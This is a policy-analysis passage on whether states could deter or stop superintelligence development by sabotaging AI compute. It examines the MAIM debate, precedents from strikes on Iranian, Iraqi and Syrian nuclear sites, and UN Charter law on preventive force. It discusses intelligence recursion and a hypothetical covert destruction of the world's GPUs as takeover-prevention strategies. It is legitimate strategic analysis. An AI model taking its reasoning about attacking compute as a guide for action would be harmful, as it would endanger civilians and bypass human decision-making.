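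American and Iranian officials held further talks in February 2026. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's retaliation included the drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

Because the attackers openly claimed the June 2025 strikes, Iran knew which governments had bombed it, what they objected to and whom to negotiate with, and other countries could try to mediate. An anonymous attack would have allowed none of this. But within about eight months the attackers had decided to use force again, so the first attack had not produced a settlement they accepted. This does not prove that Iran had rebuilt its nuclear programme, because the attackers had other complaints by then.

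The example suggests how a believable threat could fail. Suppose a government thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of being struck if it rebuilds and a 60 per cent chance if it complies. Its expected payoff is −32 if it rebuilds and −36 if it complies, so it rebuilds. Nobody knows what probabilities Iran's leaders had in mind, but they had twice come under attack during a period of negotiations, so they would have found a promise of safety hard to believe.

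Syria, however, is not known to have rebuilt its reactor at Al Kibar after Israel's unclaimed strike in 2007. The target was a single building whose purpose was obvious to both governments, so Syria could presumably tell who had attacked and what they demanded without a public claim.

### Does MAIM need to name the attacker?

Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, defending MAIM in AI Frontiers, go further, arguing that deterrence does not depend on attribution. Sabotage is meant to stop an imminent threat, not to retaliate for an attack, so a developer who expects it may hold back without knowing which state would carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja also think states can explain their limits through continuing talks and, if this fails, can use minor sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line.

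Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish claiming a particular act from announcing a general rule. A state could declare that it would disable any project in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, which they call an intelligence recursion. It could then sabotage such a project without ever admitting it. The rival would know the rule and could avoid punishment by following it. This seems to be the best alternative to a claim, but it works only if the warning comes first. Someone who secretly destroyed the world's AI compute would have given no warning, and publishing the rule afterwards would point investigators towards them.

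Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the rule would be clear enough. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a developer could advance in small steps and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. Schelling described the same tactic with a child told not to go into the water. The child dips its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming out of sight.

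Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague limit can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. But the limit probably doesn't need to be exact if both sides prefer to stay well away from it.

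Wildeford and Delaney's other main objection is that a rival can deter the sabotage itself. American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might decide that sabotaging an American AI project was more dangerous than letting it continue. If American leaders expected China to reason this way, they would not believe its threat. An anonymous attacker would worry less about retaliation, so its threat would be more believable in that respect, but its victims would still not know how to satisfy it.

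Even if a rival believes a threat, the threatened harm may be too small to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and other researchers at RAND that a state which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. This is the top row of the table, where a strike destroys only the new chips. The rival must then think the threat 80 per cent likely to be carried out, even if compliance is perfectly safe. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful if it pushed a determined rival towards less risky methods or made it spend money protecting its sites. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can verify each other's AI work, and do not claim that it could stop superintelligence forever.

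Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives the strategy about a 25 per cent chance of success. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still expect the strategy to fail.

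He also thinks the United States would be more willing to accept a slowdown if China limited its own AI development. Such a limit would offer some of the assurance that a one-sided threat lacks, because a state that stopped its own work would have less to gain from weakening its rival. An attacker who had destroyed everyone's chips could make a similar offer by giving up its own, if others could check.

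### Seeing who has complied

To make a conditional threat, the attacker must be able to tell who is rebuilding. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States and China cannot observe each other's AI progress well enough. Counting chips and data centres may miss a better algorithm, as many American officials discovered when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Progress may also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work may be spread over many laboratories. Spying can also worsen relations, because a rival cannot easily tell whether a spy is there to monitor its technology or steal it.

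Arnold describes two errors American officials might make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack, or they might overlook a real breakthrough. In the example, the first error raises the chance that a government is struck after complying, and the second lowers the chance that it is struck after rebuilding. Suppose an attacker finds and strikes 60 per cent of the governments that rebuild. This would be enough to deter rebuilding if the attacker never struck governments that complied. If it also struck 30 per cent of those, it would need to strike just over 61 per cent of the governments that rebuild, so rebuilding would again be the better choice.

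Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but think this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to notice it, and they want inspections to improve the evidence. An attacker that claimed responsibility could ask for inspections too. An anonymous attacker would have to rely on spying, and a government that wanted to prove its innocence would not know whom to invite to inspect.

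### Could the United States and China deny each other AI?

If threats are unreliable, each power might try to make the other's AI development physically impossible. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could do this, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere.

Because the industry is growing, it is difficult to deny a country AI compute for long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 units of compute and expects to add 150 next year and 300 the year after. If an attacker destroys 90 units now, the country has 160 units after one year instead of 250, a shortfall of 36 per cent. After two years it has 460 instead of 550, a shortfall of 16 per cent. This assumes that factories keep working and that investors keep paying for data centres that might be bombed. If private investors withdrew, a frightened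 government might pay instead.

A partial attack could help the project it was meant to stop. Suppose the leading developer was using 20 of the country's 100 units of computing capacity, and most of the rest served ordinary customers. If an attacker destroyed half the total and the government gave the developer 90 per cent of what was left, the developer would have 45 units, more than twice as many as before.

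China would have more to destroy than the United States would, because American companies own far more compute. But China depends more heavily on imported chips and might find its losses harder to replace. Either country could probably gain some time by attacking. The Russian data centres that Ukraine struck in October 2026 may take months or years to repair, and a country that had lost hundreds of sites at once would have to compete with everyone else for new equipment.

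But neither could count on a permanent halt without striking repeatedly, and each strike would give the other side a stronger reason to retaliate, hide its work and put its best developers under military control. Hidden projects are also harder to inspect, so a long campaign of strikes could ruin the conditions for a later agreement. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action seemed at the time to have delayed the programme, but five months later the United States was bombing Iran again.

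## How states judge openly declared preventive strikes

A government that openly destroyed foreign data centres to prevent a future danger would have to justify itself to other governments. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The Charter allows two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force to keep the peace, though any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Under Article 51, a state may also defend itself or help another state do so "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed.

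A state that relies on Article 51 must immediately report its actions to the Council, which a covert attacker cannot do without revealing itself. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice treated a missing report as a possible sign that a state did not believe it was defending itself. But a report doesn't make an attack lawful. Russia cited Article 51 when it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and attached a speech by Vladimir Putin as its justification, according to the Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the UN.

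### Pre-emptive and preventive force

In December 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into New York and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

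Lawyers still use the *Caroline* formula to judge a state that strikes first. A pre-emptive strike may pass the test because it aims to forestall an attack believed to be imminent. A preventive strike aims to stop a threat that may arise later, so there is usually time to try something else. The United States accepts self-defence against an imminent attack but has never adopted a theory of preventive self-defence, according to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), whose author used to help draft American reports to the UN Security Council. Even in 2003, the American legal argument for invading Iraq was that Iraq had broken the terms of a ceasefire set by the Council.

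Governments disagree about what "imminent" means. Most of the Tallinn experts would let a state act in its last window of opportunity, if an enemy is clearly committed to attacking and waiting would leave the state unable to defend itself. This is probably the best legal argument for striking an AI project, since a country might be unable to resist a rival's superintelligence once it was running. But the argument requires an enemy who has decided to attack, so it doesn't cover a developer who might build a dangerous system by mistake.

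An illegal act can still be legitimate, in the sense that other states accept it as justified. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the UN Security Council's permission, and an independent commission of experts later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. Governments show whether they accept an act by supporting, condemning or punishing it. Silence is harder to interpret, because a silent government may agree with the attacker or be afraid of it.

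### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Eleven people died, one of them French. Israel announced the attack the next day, saying that Iraq had meant to use the reactor to make atomic bombs and that Israel would have been the target. It said it had attacked then because the reactor would soon have been running, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin promised that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy now known as the Begin doctrine.

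Israel argued that this was its last safe chance to strike, not that Iraq was about to attack. Few governments accepted the argument. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and allowed inspections, and Israel had done neither. On 19 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. The resolution called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspectors and declared Iraq entitled to redress, noting that Israel had acknowledged responsibility. That acknowledgement removed any dispute about who should pay, but Israel never paid Iraq compensation.

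The Council imposed no sanctions, which the United States would probably have vetoed. Just Security quotes an American statement objecting that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or planned an attack, and that the capacity to destroy another state was not sufficient grounds for force. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the UN, objected more narrowly that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The United States withheld some F-16 fighters that Israel had ordered and released them about two months later.

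Many Americans came to see Israel's 1981 attack more favourably after the United States itself fought Iraq in 1991. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary during that war, thanked the man who had commanded Israel's air force at the time of the attack for making his job easier.

Historians have since given reasons to doubt that the strike succeeded. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources and finds that the attack made Iraq's route to a bomb slower and more difficult, but also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to make nuclear weapons. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Saddam Hussein had committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the nuclear site, and Iraq might have got its bomb if he had not given other countries a reason to attack him in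 1991. Some researchers also doubt that the reactor was well suited to making plutonium for a weapon.

The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this kind of result the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run. Iraq is only one case, and nobody can know what it would have done with an intact reactor. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right, governments that changed their minds about Osirak after 1991 were crediting Israel with stopping a programme that its attack had helped to start. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* looks at the wider record and similarly warns that a strike can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

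The strike on Osirak did little lasting damage to Israel's relations with the United States, but Israeli analysts still count foreign opposition among the risks of the Begin doctrine. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Tel Aviv research institute INSS, points out that other countries regard such strikes as aggression and might respond with sanctions. That risk may help explain why Israel stayed silent about its next strike on a reactor, at Al Kibar.

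### Two American letters about Iran

The United States reported both of its recent campaigns against Iran to the Security Council. The first report, the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025), came five days after American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. The United States invoked collective self-defence on behalf of Israel, at which Iran had fired hundreds of missiles in 2024. It said the strikes targeted only the nuclear programme and that peaceful measures were exhausted. The claim about peaceful measures would have answered Kirkpatrick's 1981 objection if other governments had believed it.

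In its letter of June 2025, the United States said its strikes were meant to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium and stop it from "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon". It did not claim that Iran already had a weapon or was about to use one, so the strikes look preventive under the *Caroline* formula. Israel had begun its own attack nine days before the American one and called it pre-emptive.

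The second report, the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), followed the start of the second campaign. This time the United States claimed to be defending itself as well as Israel, and said its aims included protecting American forces, other allies and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. It accused Iran of expanding its missile production to shield a revived nuclear programme. It also argued that the imminence of the threat had to be judged in light of decades of Iranian conduct, beginning with the 1979 seizure of the American embassy.

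The United States also described the 2026 campaign as the latest stage of an armed conflict already under way. If that were right, it would not have needed a new attack to justify new strikes. Just Security objects that the existence of a conflict does not settle whether a state was entitled to start fighting. The American defence secretary had also declared in June 2025 that the first strikes had led to a ceasefire and ended the war. If other states accepted the American argument, any two countries that had recently fought could bomb each other's data centres without showing a new threat.

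Just Security also doubts that the threat was imminent or that the United States had run out of peaceful options. The head of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March 2026 and wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Omani mediators had expected the nuclear talks to continue the following week. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group, was among those who defended the campaign. Its *Legal Position* (2026) argues that the strikes were lawful pre-emption against an imminent Iranian threat.

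### Who condemned the strikes on Iran

Most governments did not examine these legal arguments in public. They criticised one side, or asked both to stop.

| Government | Response in June 2025 | Response in February and March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Condemned the strikes as a gross violation of international law | Condemned them as premeditated and unprovoked aggression |
| China | Backed a draft resolution condemning attacks on Iran's nuclear sites | Called the strikes reckless aggression and objected that talks had been under way |
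| Pakistan | Called attacks on inspected nuclear sites a clear breach of international law | Condemned the attacks on Iran and Iran's attacks on Gulf states |
| Britain | Said it took no part and asked for de-escalation | Said it took no part and condemned Iran's retaliation |
| Gulf states | Condemned Israel's attacks on Iran as a clear violation of international law | Condemned Iran's attacks on them and did not mention the strikes on Iran |

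Sierra Leone made one of the clearest legal objections in the June 2025 debate. Its delegate said that the Council had not authorised the strikes and that nobody had clearly invoked self-defence against an imminent attack (United Nations, *United States Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Facilities Marks 'Perilous Turn'*). Russia relied partly on precedent, accusing the United States and Israel of violating Resolution 487, which had condemned the Osirak strike 44 years earlier (Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the United Nations, 2025).

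Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, objected on different grounds, telling the Council on the first day of Israel's attack that nuclear facilities "must never be attacked, regardless of the context or circumstances", because of the danger to people and the environment (United Nations, *9936th meeting*, 2025). He cited resolutions in which IAEA members had declared that attacks on peaceful nuclear sites violate the Charter. No such resolutions protect data centres, and destroying one would not release radiation.

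Some American allies supported the campaign of February 2026. The prime ministers of Canada and Australia both said they supported the United States in acting to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but neither gave a legal argument in the passages quoted in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). Britain, France and Germany said they had not participated and avoided judging whether the strikes were lawful. Colombia's delegate told the Council that no state could claim a right to attack another to change its government, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*.

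PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) noted that most of the Council's fifteen members did not explicitly condemn the United States and Israel on 28 February. Outside the Council, many governments avoided commenting on the first strikes but condemned Iran's retaliation, and PBS suggested that they might have been thinking of Donald Trump. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they thought the strikes were justified. Spain and, at first, Britain limited their military cooperation with the United States, which suggests that some allies had doubts.

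The Gulf states' reaction changed the most, clearly because Iran had started bombing them. In June 2025 the Gulf Cooperation Council (2025) condemned Israel for violating Iran's sovereignty. On 1 March 2026 its ministers condemned Iran's attacks on their own territory as a breach of international law "regardless of any justifications or pretexts", according to Qatar News Agency's *50th Extraordinary GCC Ministerial Council Issues Statement Following Iranian Attacks* (2026). Iran said it was attacking only American bases and assets. The ministers replied that it had hit civilian sites and homes, and that they had promised not to let anyone attack Iran from their territory.

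The Security Council sided with the Gulf states on 11 March, when it adopted Resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution demanded that Iran stop attacking the Gulf states and Jordan. AFP (2026) reported that it did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. China's ambassador said the text did not reflect the wider causes of the conflict, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council adopts resolution demanding end to Iran strikes*. Middle East Eye reported that the Council rejected a Russian resolution calling on all sides to stop fighting.

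The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, which campaigns against mass atrocities, accused Council members of double standards for condemning Iran more strongly than the states that had attacked it. The accusation is fair when applied to the first strikes. But the Gulf states had not bombed Iran, so a government could consistently condemn Iran's attacks on them even if it believed Iran had a right to defend itself against the United States.

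### How governments would judge an attack on AI compute

Someone who openly destroyed the world's AI compute would have a weaker legal case than Israel or the United States had, because the evidence of danger would be harder to check. IAEA inspectors had worked in Iran for years, and the day before Israel attacked in June 2025, the agency's board had called on Iran to correct breaches of its obligations. Governments still disagreed about whether Iran was trying to build a bomb, and Russia's ambassador reminded the UN Security Council that the United States had justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq with false claims about weapons. No international inspectors visit AI laboratories, and experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous, so even an honest attacker with good evidence would be asking governments to trust a private forecast.

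A state that claimed an attack on AI computing also could not accuse its victims of breaking an agreed rule. Iran had promised in the NPT not to build nuclear weapons. That promise gave other states a reason to regard Iran's conduct as their concern, although a breach would not in itself have entitled anyone to bomb Iran. No comparable treaty forbids countries from training powerful AI systems. A government that had encouraged its companies to build data centres would have done nothing illegal, and might reasonably ask what authority the attacker had to stop it.

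Most of the damage would be to civilian property. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, so an attacker would have to explain why it had destroyed chips that ran translation services or helped doctors read scans. It could answer that someone might use the same chips to train a dangerous system next year. That is true of almost any large group of AI chips, but the United States rejected this kind of argument, based on what a target could be used for, in 1981. An attacker that struck only one laboratory's training site and left ordinary data centres alone would have a much better case.

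If an attack destroyed data centres in dozens of countries, nearly every government would be judging damage to its own property or its allies'. Many of the countries hit would have threatened nobody, so their position would be closer to that of the Gulf states in March 2026 than to Iran's. Bahrain told the Council that it was not a party to any conflict, though it had suffered 808 Iranian missile and drone attacks in about four months, according to the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge* (2026). Governments that had avoided judging the attack on Iran readily condemned the attacks on its neighbours.

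Governments would probably react differently to a narrow attack and a global one. If the United States openly destroyed one Chinese AI project, its allies might say that they had taken no part, express concern about the project and call for calm, as many did over Iran. They would find it much harder to ignore an attack that openly destroyed everyone's chips, because they would be victims too. The comparison is uncertain because Iran's attacks also killed people, and a bloodless attack on chips might cause less public anger. The Gulf states also had other reasons to side with Washington, which protects them.

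### Why a company cannot claim self-defence

Article 51 protects the right to respond to an armed attack "against a Member of the United Nations", and only states can be members. A company that feared a rival's AI could ask its government for help, but it would have no right of self-defence under international law if it destroyed the rival's data centres itself. A letter from the company to the Security Council explaining the attack would not legally count as an Article 51 report.

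The company's staff could still argue in a criminal court that they had acted to prevent a greater harm, but such defences generally require an immediate danger and no reasonable alternative. A defendant who had spent months preparing to destroy thousands of machines would struggle to show either, especially if nobody had warned the police. An acquittal would not oblige foreign governments to accept the attack as lawful.

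A government could not solve the problem by telling the company to attack. That could make the attack the state's own act, which the government could justify only as a response to an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation.

A company would also be less likely to be treated as legitimate. Other states probably showed restraint towards the United States in 2026 partly because it protects its allies, buys their exports and can punish governments that criticise it. A company has no comparable influence over most governments unless they fear its AI, and that fear would give them a reason to act against it as soon as they could.

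### The case for enforcing rules announced in advance

In a March 2023 article for TIME magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down the largest computing clusters, limit the computing power anyone may use to train AI, and make international agreements to enforce the limit. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wanted states to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at the risk of war. This public proposal is quite different from the burning of all GPUs that he had imagined. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, again argued for a worldwide halt enforced by states in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

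Under Yudkowsky's proposal, states would agree on a rule and publish it before anyone used force. A country could keep its data centres safe by staying within the limit or accepting inspection. An unannounced pivotal act carries no such conditional threat. The proposal would also avoid most of the damage to bystanders, because enforcers would strike a site that broke the rule and leave hospitals' computers alone. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose also keeps physical disruption as a last resort.

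An agreement would strengthen each of the weak points in the claimant's case. Inspectors could supply evidence that did not come from a single government. The claimant could cite a written prohibition. Members would have consented to inspections and penalties, and a warning would give a suspected violator time to show that it had done nothing wrong. Because many governments would share the decision, a strike would look less like one country's attempt to cripple its competitors.

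Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a coordinated halt with a world in which countries hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage, as in MAIM. They rate the risk of war as low under a halt and high under threats of sabotage, and count international legitimacy among the advantages of a halt. They also say that a halt would be hard to put in place and is not a complete strategy. The ratings are their own judgements, and the low rating applies to a world where the major powers have already agreed to halt. Bombing a powerful country that refused to join would be much more dangerous.

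International approval might also win over the attacker's own citizens. In survey experiments published in 2011, the political scientist Joseph Grieco and colleagues found that Americans were more willing to support a war if an international organisation endorsed it. The endorsement mattered most to people who had little confidence in the president but valued international organisations, and who seemed to treat it as a second opinion. Approval could be especially useful before a strike on AI compute, because most voters cannot judge the technical evidence and many would suspect their leaders of acting for commercial reasons. But the experiments were about conventional wars, so they do not show how people would react to a strike that also cut off services they used every day.

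### Vetoes, selective enforcement and war

An AI treaty could not by itself make it lawful to bomb a country that had not joined. Treaties do not bind outsiders, and the UN Charter prevails over any agreement that conflicts with it. Members of the AI treaty might consent in advance to the use of force on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent removes the need for the Security Council's approval, and a government could try to withdraw its consent after the aircraft had taken off.

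To justify a strike on a country outside the treaty, the enforcers would need a UN Security Council vote or a real claim of self-defence. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. China and Russia have already vetoed a resolution about shipping in the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran conflict. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, could each veto any action against themselves. The Council could therefore authorise a strike on a data centre in a small country much more easily than on one in California or Shenzhen.

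The veto would also protect an attacker. If the United States destroyed foreign data centres without permission, it could block any Security Council resolution condemning it. The victims would then have to take their complaint to the General Assembly, which can condemn an act but cannot impose binding sanctions. A state that claimed an attack but had neither a veto nor an ally with one could expect to be treated more like Iran.

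Governments would struggle to accept selective enforcement as legitimate. Arab governments have long objected that Israel, which has not joined the NPT, attacks the nuclear sites of countries that have. The observer for the League of Arab States repeated this objection in the Council in February 2026. An AI treaty would invite a similar objection if the United States and China kept large supervised data centres and threatened to bomb countries that built smaller ones without supervision. Equal limits and inspections for all members would weaken the objection, but the United States and China have the most to lose from equal limits.

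Yudkowsky accepts that enforcement could lead to war and argues that the alternative is worse. If a strike on a nuclear power's AI project has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that kills a tenth of humanity, the expected loss is 1 per cent of humanity. If the project would otherwise kill everyone with probability *p*, and the strike reliably prevents this, the strike saves more lives in expectation than it takes whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. The choice is easy for someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

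The result depends on the strike working. If the strike only delays the project, and there is a one in ten chance that the delay averts the catastrophe, *p* has to be above 10 per cent. If the strike also drives the project into hiding, as the attack on Osirak seems to have done to Iraq's nuclear programme, it could raise *p*. The risk of nuclear war could also be much worse than a 10 per cent chance of losing a tenth of humanity. None of these numbers can be measured, and the government under attack would make its own estimates, in which its project was probably safe.

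If governments accepted such a calculation as a justification for force, any state that was frightened enough could use it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing to build AGI. It argues that a country has an incentive to attack if it believes a rival's AI would let that rival dominate it, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to. The attacking country might not care whether the AI was under control, but could still claim to be bombing data centres to save humanity.
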